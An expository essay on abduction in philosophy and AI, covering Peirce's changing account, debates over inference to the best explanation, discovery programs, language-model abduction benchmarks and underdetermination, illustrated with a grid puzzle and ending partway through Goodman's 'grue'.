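# Abduction in human and machine reasoning: inferring the hidden rule behind observed examples

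## Deduction, induction and abduction

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, a person wakes to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained overnight, or a geologist finds fish remains far inland and supposes that the sea once covered the place. Neither hypothesis is certain (dew also wets lawns), and both go beyond what was observed. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) brought abduction into modern logic. Before about 1865, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, logicians commonly sorted arguments into deductive ones, whose conclusions must be true if the premises are, and inductive ones, whose conclusions are only probable. Peirce came to think that the second class contained two quite different kinds of inference.

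In the lawn and fossil examples, the reasoner guesses a single past event, but abduction can also involve guessing a rule. Psychologists and AI researchers study this with puzzles in which a solver sees a few examples and has to work out the rule they follow.

### A puzzle with a hidden rule

The best known of these puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 as a measure of machine intelligence. Johnson, Vong and colleagues describe the format in *Fast and Flexible* (2021), which reports an experiment with human solvers. Each puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid, and the same unstated procedure, the hidden rule, turns every input into its output. The solver then receives a new input and has to draw its output, choosing the grid's height and width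 and the colour of every cell. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and there are ten colours.

Each of the 1,000 puzzles has its own rule. In one, red and yellow objects have to line up with a blue one. In another, the solver has to count the objects of each kind and return the most common. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle, and after each one they learned only whether their grid was right.

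Chollet's original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 is a later set of grid puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games.

A puzzle much smaller than most of Chollet's can show the reasoning involved. In a row of ten cells, numbered from the left, a red square moves towards a blue bar. The first three columns of numbers below are the puzzle, and the last two show the answers given by two rules that a solver might think of.

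| | Red starts | Bar | Red ends | "Move three cells right" | "Move right until touching the bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pair 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New input | 1 | 8 | ? | 4 | 7 |

In both pairs, three empty cells separate the square from the bar, so a square that moves three cells also reaches the bar, and both rules fit. In the new input the gap is six cells, so the rules give different outputs. The puzzle's maker had one rule in mind, the intended rule, but the solver cannot tell from the two pairs which one it is.

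### Beans in a bag

Peirce's first well-known account of the different inferences, from 1878, uses a bag of beans. The example consists of a rule about the bag, a case (where a handful of beans came from) and a result (the handful's colour). Any two can serve as premises, with the third as the conclusion.

| | Deduction | Induction | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Case: this handful came from this bag | Rule: every bean in this bag is white |
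| Premise | Case: this handful came from this bag | Result: this handful is white | Result: this handful is white |
| Conclusion | Result: this handful is white | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Case: this handful came from this bag |

Peirce first used the word "hypothesis" for what he later called abduction. In his example, he walks into a room with several bags in it and a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds that one bag contains only white beans, and he guesses that the handful came from that bag.

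The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why there are only three forms. Swapping the deduction's conclusion with its rule gives induction, and swapping the conclusion with the case gives hypothesis. The only other swap exchanges the two premises, which leaves the deduction unchanged. Both new forms are deductively invalid, because the bag in the induction may still contain a black bean, and the beans in the hypothesis may have come from a second bag of white beans.

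Peirce thought induction and hypothesis differ in what they infer, not only in how their sentences are arranged. Induction goes from some facts to more facts of the same sort, such as from observed beans to unobserved ones. Hypothesis goes to a fact of a different sort, often one that nobody could observe directly. Countless documents and monuments refer to Napoleon, for example, and a reader infers that he existed. Peirce considered hypothesis bolder than induction but a weaker form of argument.

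The same three forms have a compact mathematical version. Corfield (2025), in *Charles Peirce, Inference and Category Theory*, treats them as three ways of completing a triangle of functions. Let *f* go from a set *A* to a set *B*, let *g* go from *B* to *C*, and let *h* go straight from *A* to *C*, with the condition that applying *f* and then *g* gives the same answer as *h*:

*g*(*f*(*a*)) = *h*(*a*) for every *a* in *A*.

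In the bean example, *A* is the handful, *B* is the contents of the bag and *C* is the set of colours. The function *f* identifies each bean in the handful as one from the bag (the case), *g* gives the colour of every bean in the bag (the rule), and *h* gives the colour of each bean in the handful (the result). Working out *h* from *f* and *g* is deduction, looking for *g* given *f* and *h* is induction, and looking for *f* given *g* and *h* is abduction.

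The red-square puzzle fits this triangle. *A* is the set of two example inputs, *B* is the set of all possible inputs, and *C* is the set of possible outputs. The solver knows which inputs are the examples (*f*) and what their outputs are (*h*), and wants a rule *g* for all inputs. "Move three cells right" and "move right until touching the bar" are both candidates for *g*. They agree on *A* but differ on some other inputs in *B*. So under the 1878 scheme, working out the rule of an ARC puzzle is induction.

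Hypothesis, in the 1878 sense, would need a different puzzle. Suppose the solver already knows that a bar stops a red square in the cell before it. A red square sits in cell 6, and a card hides the last four cells of the row. The solver guesses that there is a bar in cell 7. The solver has inferred a case from a known rule and an observed result, and may be wrong, since something else may have stopped the square.

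Peirce himself noticed that the border between the two was not always sharp. His example was the expansion of water. A few measurements of a fixed mass of water suggest that its relative volume *v* depends on its temperature *t* through a formula such as

*v* = 1 + *at* + *bt*² + *ct*³,

and further measurements at other temperatures bear this out. Peirce classed the inference as an induction but granted that inferences of this type can look a good deal like hypotheses. With the form of the equation settled, he added, finding *a*, *b* and *c* is only arithmetic. This is close to the position of someone with the red-square puzzle, for whom "end = start + 3" is a formula of just this kind. What the arithmetic cannot supply is the form of the equation, or the thought that the bar has anything to do with it.

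### The later view: proposing, predicting, testing

Peirce later revised his distinction between abduction and induction. In the manuscript of his eighth Lowell Lecture, *MS 475-476* (1903), he stood by his 1878 paper but admitted a mistake in his 1883 paper on probable inference. He wrote that he had been so absorbed in induction that he had confused abduction with one variety of it. He had also stopped using the syllogisms to introduce the subject, because they conveyed little to anyone who didn't already know syllogistic logic well. Another draft page of the manuscript describes the division into three as almost peculiar to himself. By 1910 he conceded that almost everything he had printed before 1900 mixed up hypothesis and induction to some extent.

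In Peirce's later view, the three inferences are stages of an inquiry, each with a different function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the inquirer first observes something surprising and uses abduction to propose a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. The inquirer then uses deduction to work out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were, and runs experiments to test those consequences. Peirce now used "induction" to mean this whole process of testing. If the predictions come true, the inquirer deduces more of them. If they fail, the inquirer returns to abduction and looks for a new hypothesis that explains both the original surprise and the results of the failed test.

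In a 1901 passage quoted by Corfield, Peirce wrote, "Abduction seeks a theory. Induction seeks for facts." He complained that treating the two as a single argument was one of the most common confusions in logic. Both lead people to accept a hypothesis because the facts are what they would expect if it were true, but a person using abduction starts with facts and no theory, while a person using induction starts with a theory and looks for facts.

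Peirce also held that abduction is "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea", as quoted in Douven's *Peirce on Abduction* (2025) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *MS 841* (1908), a set of drafts in which he calls abduction "retroduction", he compares science to a bridge under construction: deduction makes ideas explicit and induction evaluates them, but only retroduction lays each new plank. In *MS 473-474* (1903), the manuscript of the seventh Lowell Lecture, he wrote that induction concludes that a hypothesis is true because its predictions have held, though further trials may correct that conclusion.

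The red-square puzzle can be solved in these stages. A solver looks at pair 1 alone, sees the square go from cell 1 to cell 4, and makes a poor abduction, guessing that red always ends in cell 4. The solver deduces that red will also end in cell 4 in pair 2, then checks, which is the inductive stage, and finds red in cell 5. Returning to the first stage with two facts to explain, the solver proposes "move three cells right". This rule accounts for both pairs and implies that red will end in cell 4 for the new input. The solver draws that grid and submits it.

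Suppose the verdict is "wrong". The solver now has three facts to explain, and the third is a reason to look at the bar, which is further from red in the new input than in either pair. "Move right until touching the bar" fits both pairs and is consistent with the failure. It gives cell 7. Suppose the verdict is now "right". The rule has passed one test that the earlier rule failed. It also predicts the result for rows the solver has never seen. For example, if red starts at 3 and the bar is at 10, red should end at 9. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, participants had three attempts, so they could return to the first stage twice before losing the puzzle.

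A row with red at 4 and the bar at 8 cannot distinguish between the two rules, because the gap is again three cells and both rules predict cell 7. In 1878 Peirce warned against testing a hypothesis only on the kind of prediction it is already known to get right. He later argued, under what he called the economy of research, that time and effort are scarce, so an inquirer should prefer the experiment that removes the most uncertainty for the time and effort it takes. For this puzzle, that means any row in which the gap is not three cells.

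### One task, several names

The same words refer to different steps of reasoning in Peirce's early work, his later work and current research.

| What the reasoner does | Peirce in 1878 | Peirce after 1900 | Research on "program induction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers an unseen fact from a known rule | hypothesis | abduction | not part of the task |
| Proposes a rule that would explain the examples | induction | abduction | program induction |
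| Checks the proposed rule against further cases | no separate name | induction | a part of program induction |

"Program induction" is the usual term in cognitive science and machine learning for finding a program, an explicit step-by-step procedure, that reproduces given pairs of inputs and outputs. Johnson and colleagues use the phrase in their subtitle, though in the text they call ARC's concepts more abductive than inductive. The two uses are consistent because "program induction" is a fixed name for a type of problem, and "abductive" describes the part of it in which people come up with a new rule.

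The meaning of "abduction" also varies. Much of AI keeps the older sense, from 1878. A diagnostic program performs abduction in this sense when it uses rules linking diseases to symptoms to work back from a patient's symptoms to a disease. Someone wrote the rules in advance, and the program finds the case. That is a much more modest achievement than finding a rule nobody has supplied, and the statement that a system "performs abduction" does not specify which of the two it did. Many philosophers now use the word for accepting the best of several explanations already proposed.

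From here on, "abduction" means what it did in Peirce's later work, proposing a hypothesis that would explain the observations if it were true. The hypothesis can be a general rule or a single fact. "Induction" means either generalising from cases or testing a hypothesis against further cases, and the wording makes clear which sense is meant. "Program induction" keeps its established meaning.

Inferring a rule such as "Move three cells right" counts as abduction in Peirce's later sense. In 1878, he would have called it induction, because the rule describes a regularity, much as the formula for water does, and hardly seems to explain anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his mature view was that an abduction has to produce only some explanation, not necessarily the best one, or at least something that makes a surprising observation routine. A rule that turns every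 example input into its output meets that requirement.

The stronger reason to call this abduction is that the solver has to supply the concepts. If the instructions had read "red moves *N* cells to the right; find *N*", the puzzle would be like finding *a*, *b* and *c* once the equation for water is known, and "induction" would be a good word for it. ARC puzzles come without such instructions, so before checking anything, the solver has to think of distance, or of contact with the bar, as something that might matter. Corfield similarly distinguishes problems whose concepts are all in place beforehand from problems in which the reasoner has to form them.

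Having two words also helps because a solver can have one ability without the other. A solver who never thinks of the bar will not get to cell 7 by reasoning, however carefully they check the rules they do think of. Another may immediately think of the bar and five other rules, but submit the first of them without checking it against pair 2.

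## Proposing a hypothesis and choosing the best one

Thinking of the bar and choosing the rule that uses it are separate steps, and philosophers still disagree about which one "abduction" should name. Much of the disagreement goes back to a short argument form in Peirce's 1903 Harvard lectures, in the passage now headed *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. The form has two premises and a conclusion, and the red-square puzzle fits it.

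| | Peirce's form | The red-square puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Someone observes a surprising fact, C. | Red goes from cell 1 to 4 in one pair and from cell 2 to 5 in the other. |
| Second premise | If A were true, C would be a matter of course. | If red always moves right until it touches the bar, it would end in exactly these cells. |
| Conclusion | There is reason to suspect that A is true. | There is reason to suspect that red always moves right until it touches the bar. |

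An incident from Peirce's travels fits too. After landing at a seaport in a Turkish province, he met a man on horseback, surrounded by four horsemen holding a canopy over the man's head. Peirce could think of nobody but the governor who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that this was the governor. Here C is the canopy, and A is the hypothesis that the man is the governor.

Peirce used "surprising" to mean contrary to expectation, and some philosophers hold that abduction requires surprise. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans*, a chapter in a book on how scientists interpret experiments, disputes this with a case from psychology. Edward Tolman already knew how rats had behaved in a six-unit maze, so similar results from a fourteen-unit maze probably did not surprise him. He still inferred that rats navigate with a mental map, because a map would explain what they did. Someone solving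 a grid puzzle is in much the same position, since red's arrival in cell 4 lacks an explanation even though it contradicts no expectation.

The second premise requires that A lead us to expect C, with certainty or high probability. The conclusion is deliberately modest. Peirce thought an argument could be weak and still perfectly logical, as long as the reasoner doesn't overstate its strength. He compared an abduction to putting a case on a court's docket, which commits the court to hearing the case but not to a verdict.

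### Frankfurt's objection

In 1958 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise of Peirce's argument, which says that if A were true, C would be a matter of course. The reasoner must therefore have thought of A before drawing the conclusion. So hypotheses cannot come from this form of argument, even though Peirce called abduction the only logical operation that introduces new ideas.

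Peirce noticed this himself. Directly after stating the form, he wrote that nobody can conjecture A "until its entire content is already present in the premiss". He then asked where that content comes from. In his view, reasoning is thinking under self-control, and self-control can hold ideas back but "originates nothing". A series of controlled acts also has to start somewhere, so the material of a hypothesis must ultimately come from "the uncontrolled part of the mind". Peirce allowed that perception might supply the material in pieces, which reasoning then combines. In the puzzle, anyone can see a red square, a bar and two things touching. The solver adds the idea that the square keeps moving until it touches the bar.

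Later scholars have tried to defend the form. Douglas Anderson replied to Frankfurt that A in the premise and A in the conclusion could occur to someone at the same moment, so that the premise comes first only in logical order. In *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, Mohammadian grants that this weakens Frankfurt's claim about timing, but notes that A could still have arisen earlier by some other route. He finds an objection by Michael Hoffmann more powerful. Universal gravitation would explain why an apple falls, which is a reason to suspect that gravitation is real, but this does not explain how Newton came to think of gravitation.

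The governor example supports Hoffmann. Suppose Peirce predicts that a governor would speak French, addresses the man in French and gets an answer. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* argues that the same form fits this test: the man speaks French, a governor would speak French as a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that he is the governor. But Peirce already had this hypothesis before the test. The form describes a relation between a hypothesis and a fact, which holds regardless of when or how anyone thought of the hypothesis.

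Frankfurt considered a more modest reading, on which abduction means adopting a hypothesis as worth investigating. The form would then filter guesses that people already have. He rejected this reading too, because infinitely many hypotheses can account for any fact, and a filter that lets them all through is useless. Peter Achinstein and Thomas Nickles made a similar complaint. To illustrate it, Mohammadian notes that a promise of a million dollars would account for his writing his paper, but that this is no reason to investigate whether there was such a promise.

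In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Igor Douven answers Frankfurt by suggesting that a hypothesis may make a fact "a matter of course" only if it explains the fact satisfactorily, which few hypotheses do. A rule for the red square might be just a list: "from cell 1 go to cell 4, from cell 2 go to cell 5". Both outputs follow from the list, but it explains neither of them. Douven leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether Peirce meant this. The suggestion makes the filter stricter, but how strict depends largely on what counts as a satisfactory explanation.

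The American philosopher Tomis Kapitan tried to repair the form by adding the premise that A is more economical than the competitors the inquirer has in mind. *Integrating Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Shaffer, 2022) goes through his attempts, which differ in their conclusions. If the conclusion is that A is more plausible than those competitors, the argument becomes deductively valid, and abduction is no longer the separate kind of reasoning Peirce insisted it was. If the conclusion is that the inquirer should provisionally accept A, the argument either reduces to the previous one or confuses abduction with accepting the best explanation. Kapitan's most useful version concludes that anyone who wants an explanation of C should examine A further.

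In his entry in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), he concludes that choosing a hypothesis to examine is practical reasoning about what to do, and that it is deductively valid when done correctly. Coming up with the hypothesis, he writes, "is not inferential at all".

Mohammadian defends Peirce against this last claim by allowing an inference to include a step that the reasoner does not control. Peirce described even deduction this way. The reasoner deliberately puts the premises together, cannot help seeing that the conclusion follows, and then deliberately accepts it. On this view, the hypothesis in abduction comes to the reasoner involuntarily, and deliberate ranking follows. This reasonably explains why Peirce called the whole process an inference, but it does not answer Frankfurt. Mohammadian thinks the 1903 form was marginal to Peirce's mature theory and that interpreters should give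 it up if it conflicts with the rest of that theory.

### Which guess to test first

The rest of Peirce's theory is about how people arrive at a short list of guesses, and what they should do with it. A physicist who meets a new phenomenon could attribute it to the conjunctions of the planets, or to a mystical word the dowager empress of China pronounced a year earlier. Peirce wrote that trillions of hypotheses are possible, yet the physicist comes close to the right one after a dozen guesses at most. He credited this to "insight", an instinct for guessing that is wrong more often than right, but not overwhelmingly so.

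Peirce explained this instinct by evolution. People who had to test every hypothesis about hunting, even the hypothesis that bare hands could kill a mammoth, would not have survived. But survival never depended on guesses about atoms, so he expected the instinct to fail there. Physicists of his time pictured molecules as tiny billiard balls, and he thought they had already learned nearly everything they could from this picture.

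Under the economy of research, an inquirer with a few guesses ranks them by the money, time, thought and energy needed to test them, along with qualities such as breadth. Mohammadian gives the example of the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who picked up a faint noise from apparently empty sky in 1964 and 1965. The best hypothesis to test first was that the noise came from New York City, whether or not anyone thought it likely, because it was the easiest to test. They only had to point the antenna at the city. To test whether pigeons nesting inside the antenna were the cause, they had to evict the birds and wash away their droppings. To rule out a recent atomic test, they had to wait a long time and see whether the noise faded. The noise turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang, an explanation they came across by chance in conversation.

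For Peirce, then, a high rank doesn't mean that a hypothesis is probably true. In the red-square puzzle, the order of the guesses hardly matters to a participant with three attempts, but one with a single attempt needs to know which rule is more likely to be correct, and how easy a rule is to test doesn't show that.

### Accepting the best explanation

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman gave this second kind of judgement its usual name, "inference to the best explanation", in a 1965 paper. The reasoner infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), which Douven revised in 2025, gives the example of two friends, Tim and Harry, who fell out badly. Someone who knows this hears that they were seen jogging together and concludes that they have made up, because that is the best explanation.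 The conclusion may no longer be reasonable if the person learns that Tim and Harry are former business partners with money matters to settle.

Peirce's form of abduction needs only one hypothesis and gives a reason to suspect that it is true. Harman's inference leads to believing the hypothesis, so it requires a comparison with other hypotheses, because a live rival would undermine the belief. Harman mainly wanted to show that generalising from examples is a special case of this inference. If every observed A has been B, a person may conclude that all A's are B's only when that generalisation is the best explanation of the observations. In the red-square puzzle, red moves three cells in both pairs, which supports "move three cells right" only if the rule explains the movement better than the bar does. The chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* points out that Harman spent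 just two sentences on how to judge which explanation is better. He mentioned simplicity, plausibility and explaining more, but said little about what any of them means.

In a 1991 book, expanded in 2004, Peter Lipton distinguished two meanings of "best": the likeliest explanation, which the evidence most supports, and the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", a power to cause sleep, is very likely but gives no understanding. Conspiracy theories are often lovely, since they trace many unrelated events to one source, but they are unlikely. Telling people to infer the likeliest explanation would hardly help them, because they are trying to find out which explanation is likely. Lipton therefore proposed that people judge loveliness and use it as a guide to likeliness.

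His main example was the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted to know why childbed fever killed more women in the first maternity ward of the Vienna Hospital than in the second. Neither an epidemic nor the hospital diet could explain the difference, because both affected the two wards alike. Women in the two wards gave birth in different positions, so Semmelweis changed the position in the first ward, but the death rate stayed the same. Medical students who had been dissecting corpses attended women only in the first ward. He had them disinfect their hands, and the death rate fell to the level of the second ward.

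In *Abduction*, Mohammadian describes Lipton's account as two filters followed by a ranking. Background beliefs and the contrast between the wards remove most of the possible explanations, and experiments remove more. If several remain, the scientist chooses the loveliest. Neither filter produces new explanations, so someone still had to think of matter from the corpses. The history was also less orderly than the example suggests. Mohammadian cites Dana Tulodziecki's finding that Semmelweis ignored available alternative explanations at several stages.

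### The best of a bad lot

A solver of the red-square puzzle might consider only two rules, "red always ends in cell 4" and "move three cells right". The second is clearly the better explanation, but it is wrong if the intended rule involves the bar. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the general objection that the best available hypothesis may be only "the best of a bad lot". A person who infers that it is true assumes that the truly best explanation is among those they have considered, and van Fraassen saw no reason to think people can count on this.

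One reply is to add the hypothesis that all the others are false, which guarantees that the list contains a true hypothesis. Lipton suggested a procedure along these lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this seldom helps because "none of these" makes no definite predictions, so it will rank badly as an explanation even when it is true. In the puzzle, for example, a solver can't use "some other rule" to work out which cell to colour red.

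Alan Musgrave and Lipton both required that the best explanation also be good enough in its own right. Nobody has given a clear standard for "good enough", though Douven and Patricia Mirabile found some evidence that people reason roughly this way in some situations. The requirement would rule out a solver's best rule if it failed one of the pairs, but not "move three cells right", which is short and clear and fits every pair shown.

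Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion instead. From the premise that one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, he infers only that it is closer to the truth than they are. This inference doesn't assume that the right hypothesis is on the list, so van Fraassen's objection doesn't apply. But the weaker conclusion is less useful to the solver, because a rule that is closer to the truth than "red always ends in cell 4" may still give the wrong grid.

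In his theory of insight, Peirce in effect claimed that people have the privilege van Fraassen doubted, at least for matters close to everyday life. For puzzles, a version of that claim is plausible without appealing to instinct. The person who made the puzzle chose a rule they could expect others to think of, so the maker and the solver are likely to find similar rules natural. Physicists have no comparable guarantee that they will think of the right law.

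### How the two ideas became one word

Harman wrote at the start of his 1965 paper that inference to the best explanation corresponded approximately to what others had called "abduction", and in 1983 Ian Hacking wrote that Peirce had used that name for it. In *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, McAuliffe (2015) traces the confusion through influential discussions by Harman, van Fraassen, Paul Thagard and Lipton, all of whom either failed to cite Peirce or cited him incorrectly. Thagard did correctly notice a forerunner of inference to the best explanation in Peirce's early work. McAuliffe concludes that "abduction" was never a proper synonym for inference to the best explanation and that Peirce is not to blame for the confusion.

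Others see more continuity. Mohammadian observes that both accounts begin with a vast number of conceivable explanations and must narrow them to a few. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* argues that scientists sometimes confirm a hypothesis by pointing out what it explains, and that calling this abduction is not a conceptual mistake just because Peirce would have called it something else.

Shaffer keeps both ideas and assigns them to different stages of an inquiry. He draws on Larry Laudan's "context of pursuit", a stage between the discovery of a hypothesis and its justification. During discovery, the inquirer establishes that a hypothesis is a possible explanation of why C happened. During pursuit, the inquirer uses practical reasons to choose which possible explanations to work on, and accepts them only for that purpose. The inquirer comes to believe a hypothesis during justification, when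 the evidence allows an inference to the best explanation. A solver can therefore treat "move until touching the bar" as possible, then as worth trying, and finally as true, with a different kind of reason for each step.

### Picking a known hypothesis or making a new one

The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani distinguishes choosing among known explanations (selective abduction) from proposing a new one (creative abduction). A doctor uses selective abduction to work out which known disease would explain a patient's symptoms, whereas the person who first proposed that disease as an explanation used creative abduction.

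Gerhard Schurz, in a 2008 paper, classified abductions by what the reasoner infers. The main divisions are facts, laws and new theoretical concepts.

| What the reasoner infers | Example |
|---|---|
| A fact | There are sandal prints on an empty beach, so someone walked there recently. |
| A law | Whatever contains sugar tastes sweet and pineapples taste sweet, so pineapples contain sugar. |
| A new concept | Certain substances all shine, conduct heat and conduct electricity, so they share an underlying nature, that of a metal. |

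A concept of this last kind is useful when it connects several regularities, unlike a "dormitive power", which explains only one effect and adds no information about it.

The red-square rule belongs with the laws because it covers every row of the puzzle, including rows that nobody has drawn. It fits only loosely, since the reasoner in the pineapple case uses a known general law to reach another, while the solver has only two examples. The rule does not require a new concept in Schurz's sense, because the solver already knows what touching is.

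Whether the solver selects or creates the rule depends on what the solver already knows. Someone who has done many such puzzles may know "move until touching" as a type of rule and only need to recognise it, which is selective abduction, while someone else may have to combine movement and contact into a rule for the first time, which is creative abduction.

Abduction can also involve less selecting than it seems to. Schurz asked why a walker who sees the sandal prints never considers cows in sandals, or the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand. He suggested that the mind unconsciously scans millions of remembered scenarios and brings up only the plausible ones. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* objects that Schurz gives no evidence for the scan. A walker who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out, even unconsciously, because it was never in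 the walker's hypothesis space, the set of explanations a person is able to consider.

### Is there a logic of discovery?

If hypotheses come from the uncontrolled part of the mind, there may be nothing for logicians to study in how people find them. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, took this view. He left the context of discovery to psychology and considered the context of justification the proper subject of a logic of science. Mohammadian found that Reichenbach first published this distinction in January 1938, in a reply to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, and that Peirce was one of the first people he used it against. Reichenbach accused Peirce of mixing the psychology of discovery with the logical relation between theories and facts. In 1951 he added that there were no logical rules for building a "discovery machine" that would take over the creative work of a genius.

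Norwood Russell Hanson replied to Reichenbach in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), arguing that if testing a hypothesis through its predictions has a logic, "so has the conceiving of an hypothesis". His favourite case was the astronomer Johannes Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. Kepler had reasons to look for some closed curve other than a circle before he had reasons to accept an ellipse. Such reasons favour a kind of hypothesis before anyone has found the particular one. This is an answer to Reichenbach because it gives reason a role before testing begins. However, these reasons only narrowed Kepler's search and did not identify the ellipse.

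Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in 1973 that discovering a law means finding a pattern in data already collected, and that some methods for doing this are better than others. In the sequence A B M C D M E F M G H M, for example, it is much quicker to notice that M returns in every third place, and then that the other letters run through the alphabet, than to write out every possible rule and check each one. Simon separated finding a pattern from the question of whether it will continue, which no method of discovery can guarantee.

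He and his colleagues later wrote a program, BACON, that looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays constant, the program reports a law. These steps are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, *D*, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, *P*. The numbers below are idealised.

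| | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planet 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Planet 3 | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Distance *D* and time *P* rise together, so the program takes their ratio, *D*/*P*. The ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for every planet. Each step is routine, and all of them come before the law has passed a test.

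BACON is a limited discovery machine, because its makers told it to consider distance and time and gave it the operations for combining them. This is like telling the solver of the red-square puzzle that the position of the bar matters. Simon's answer to Reichenbach therefore holds when the quantities and operations are already fixed, but finding them remains the harder problem. Jaakko Hintikka, whose view Shaffer discusses, concluded that abduction is a strategy of searching for answers to why-questions, not a form of inference. Schurz likewise says that patterns of abduction serve as search strategies, which should lead to a promising conjecture in a reasonable time. On this view, there can be methods for generating hypotheses even if they are nothing like the rules of deduction. According to Magnani's *An Abductive Theory of Scientific Reasoning*, artificial intelligence and cognitive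 science have made it possible to test ideas about creative thinking that philosophers used to discuss only in the abstract.

### The two halves in research on language models

Abduction has the same double meaning in research on large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed work published up to February 2026 and found no agreed definition of abduction. They propose a two-stage process in which the model generates hypotheses that could explain an observation, then selects the best one. They base this on Lipton, whom they read as covering both stages, but Mohammadian finds very little in Lipton about how anyone invents a hypothesis.

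Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, cover the second stage. According to Salimi and colleagues, in the most common format a model chooses or ranks hypotheses that the test supplies. In one well-known set, ART, the model reads two observations from an everyday story and picks the more plausible account of what happened in between. In another, DDXPlus, it ranks possible diagnoses for a patient.

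Even a test built on Peirce's early definition can have models choose a hypothesis without proposing one. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, gave models a rule, such as "everyone who had a fun time is smiling", and an observation, such as "these people are smiling". The models then chose among the hypothesis that these people had a fun time (Peirce's "case"), its negation, and the answer that neither is a good explanation.

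Other tests require a model to produce a hypothesis, for example by writing an explanation for an unusual event or supplying a missing rule. Salimi and colleagues classify Mini-ARC, a version of Chollet's puzzles on five-by-five grids, as a test of rule learning.

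## Why examples do not fix the rule

Any finite set of examples fits an unlimited number of rules. Philosophers call this underdetermination. In the red-square puzzle, for instance, at least two rules fit the examples. Because more than one rule fits, a test that asks solvers to write the rule is harder to mark than one that offers a list of choices.

A number series shows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) begins one with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Someone who is following the rule "add 2" continues with 12, 14, 16, and for that person 13, 19, 20 would be a mistake. But the same five numbers also fit rules on which 13 comes next. Let *a*ₙ be the *n*th number in the series, and take

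*a*ₙ = 2*n* + *k*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5).

The formula 2*n* + *k*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 for the first five values of *n*, whatever *k* is, because one of the brackets is always zero. For the sixth number the brackets multiply to 120, so the formula gives 12 + 120*k*, which is 12 if *k* is 0, 13 if *k* is 1/120, and any other number for some other *k*. A sixth example would rule out every value of *k* but one, but the solver could then add a bracket (*n* − 6) and again have unlimited rules that fit the examples.

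Simple rules can also fit the same examples. In an example from *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all produce the output 1. The rule may be "always answer 1", "divide the number by itself" or "reverse the digits". For the input 12, the first two rules give 1 and digit reversal gives 21.

He and colleagues also measured how often this happens by having nine language models write rules, in the form of programs, for 1,500 problems from four benchmarks. The models wrote 50,340 rules, of which 17,835 reproduced every example the model had seen. Benchmarks usually grade a rule by comparing it or its outputs with a reference answer, and He and colleagues report that this marks around 80% of "equally plausible" hypotheses as incorrect. "Plausible" here means little more than fitting the examples shown, so some of these rules may be clumsy. Still, in a benchmark where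 the answer is always "on" or "off", even the rules that also passed four hidden tests gave, on average, about 1.5 different answers per new input.

### Goodman's "grue"

In the number series, "add 2" at least looks simpler than its rivals. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example in which the good and the bad generalisation have exactly the same form. Choose some future time *t*. An object is *grue* if and only if

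- someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or
- nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue.

Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ on any emerald first observed after *t*, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

One objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered by defining a second word, *bleen*, which swaps the two colours. An object is bleen if it is blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. A person who grew up with these two words would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if observed before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

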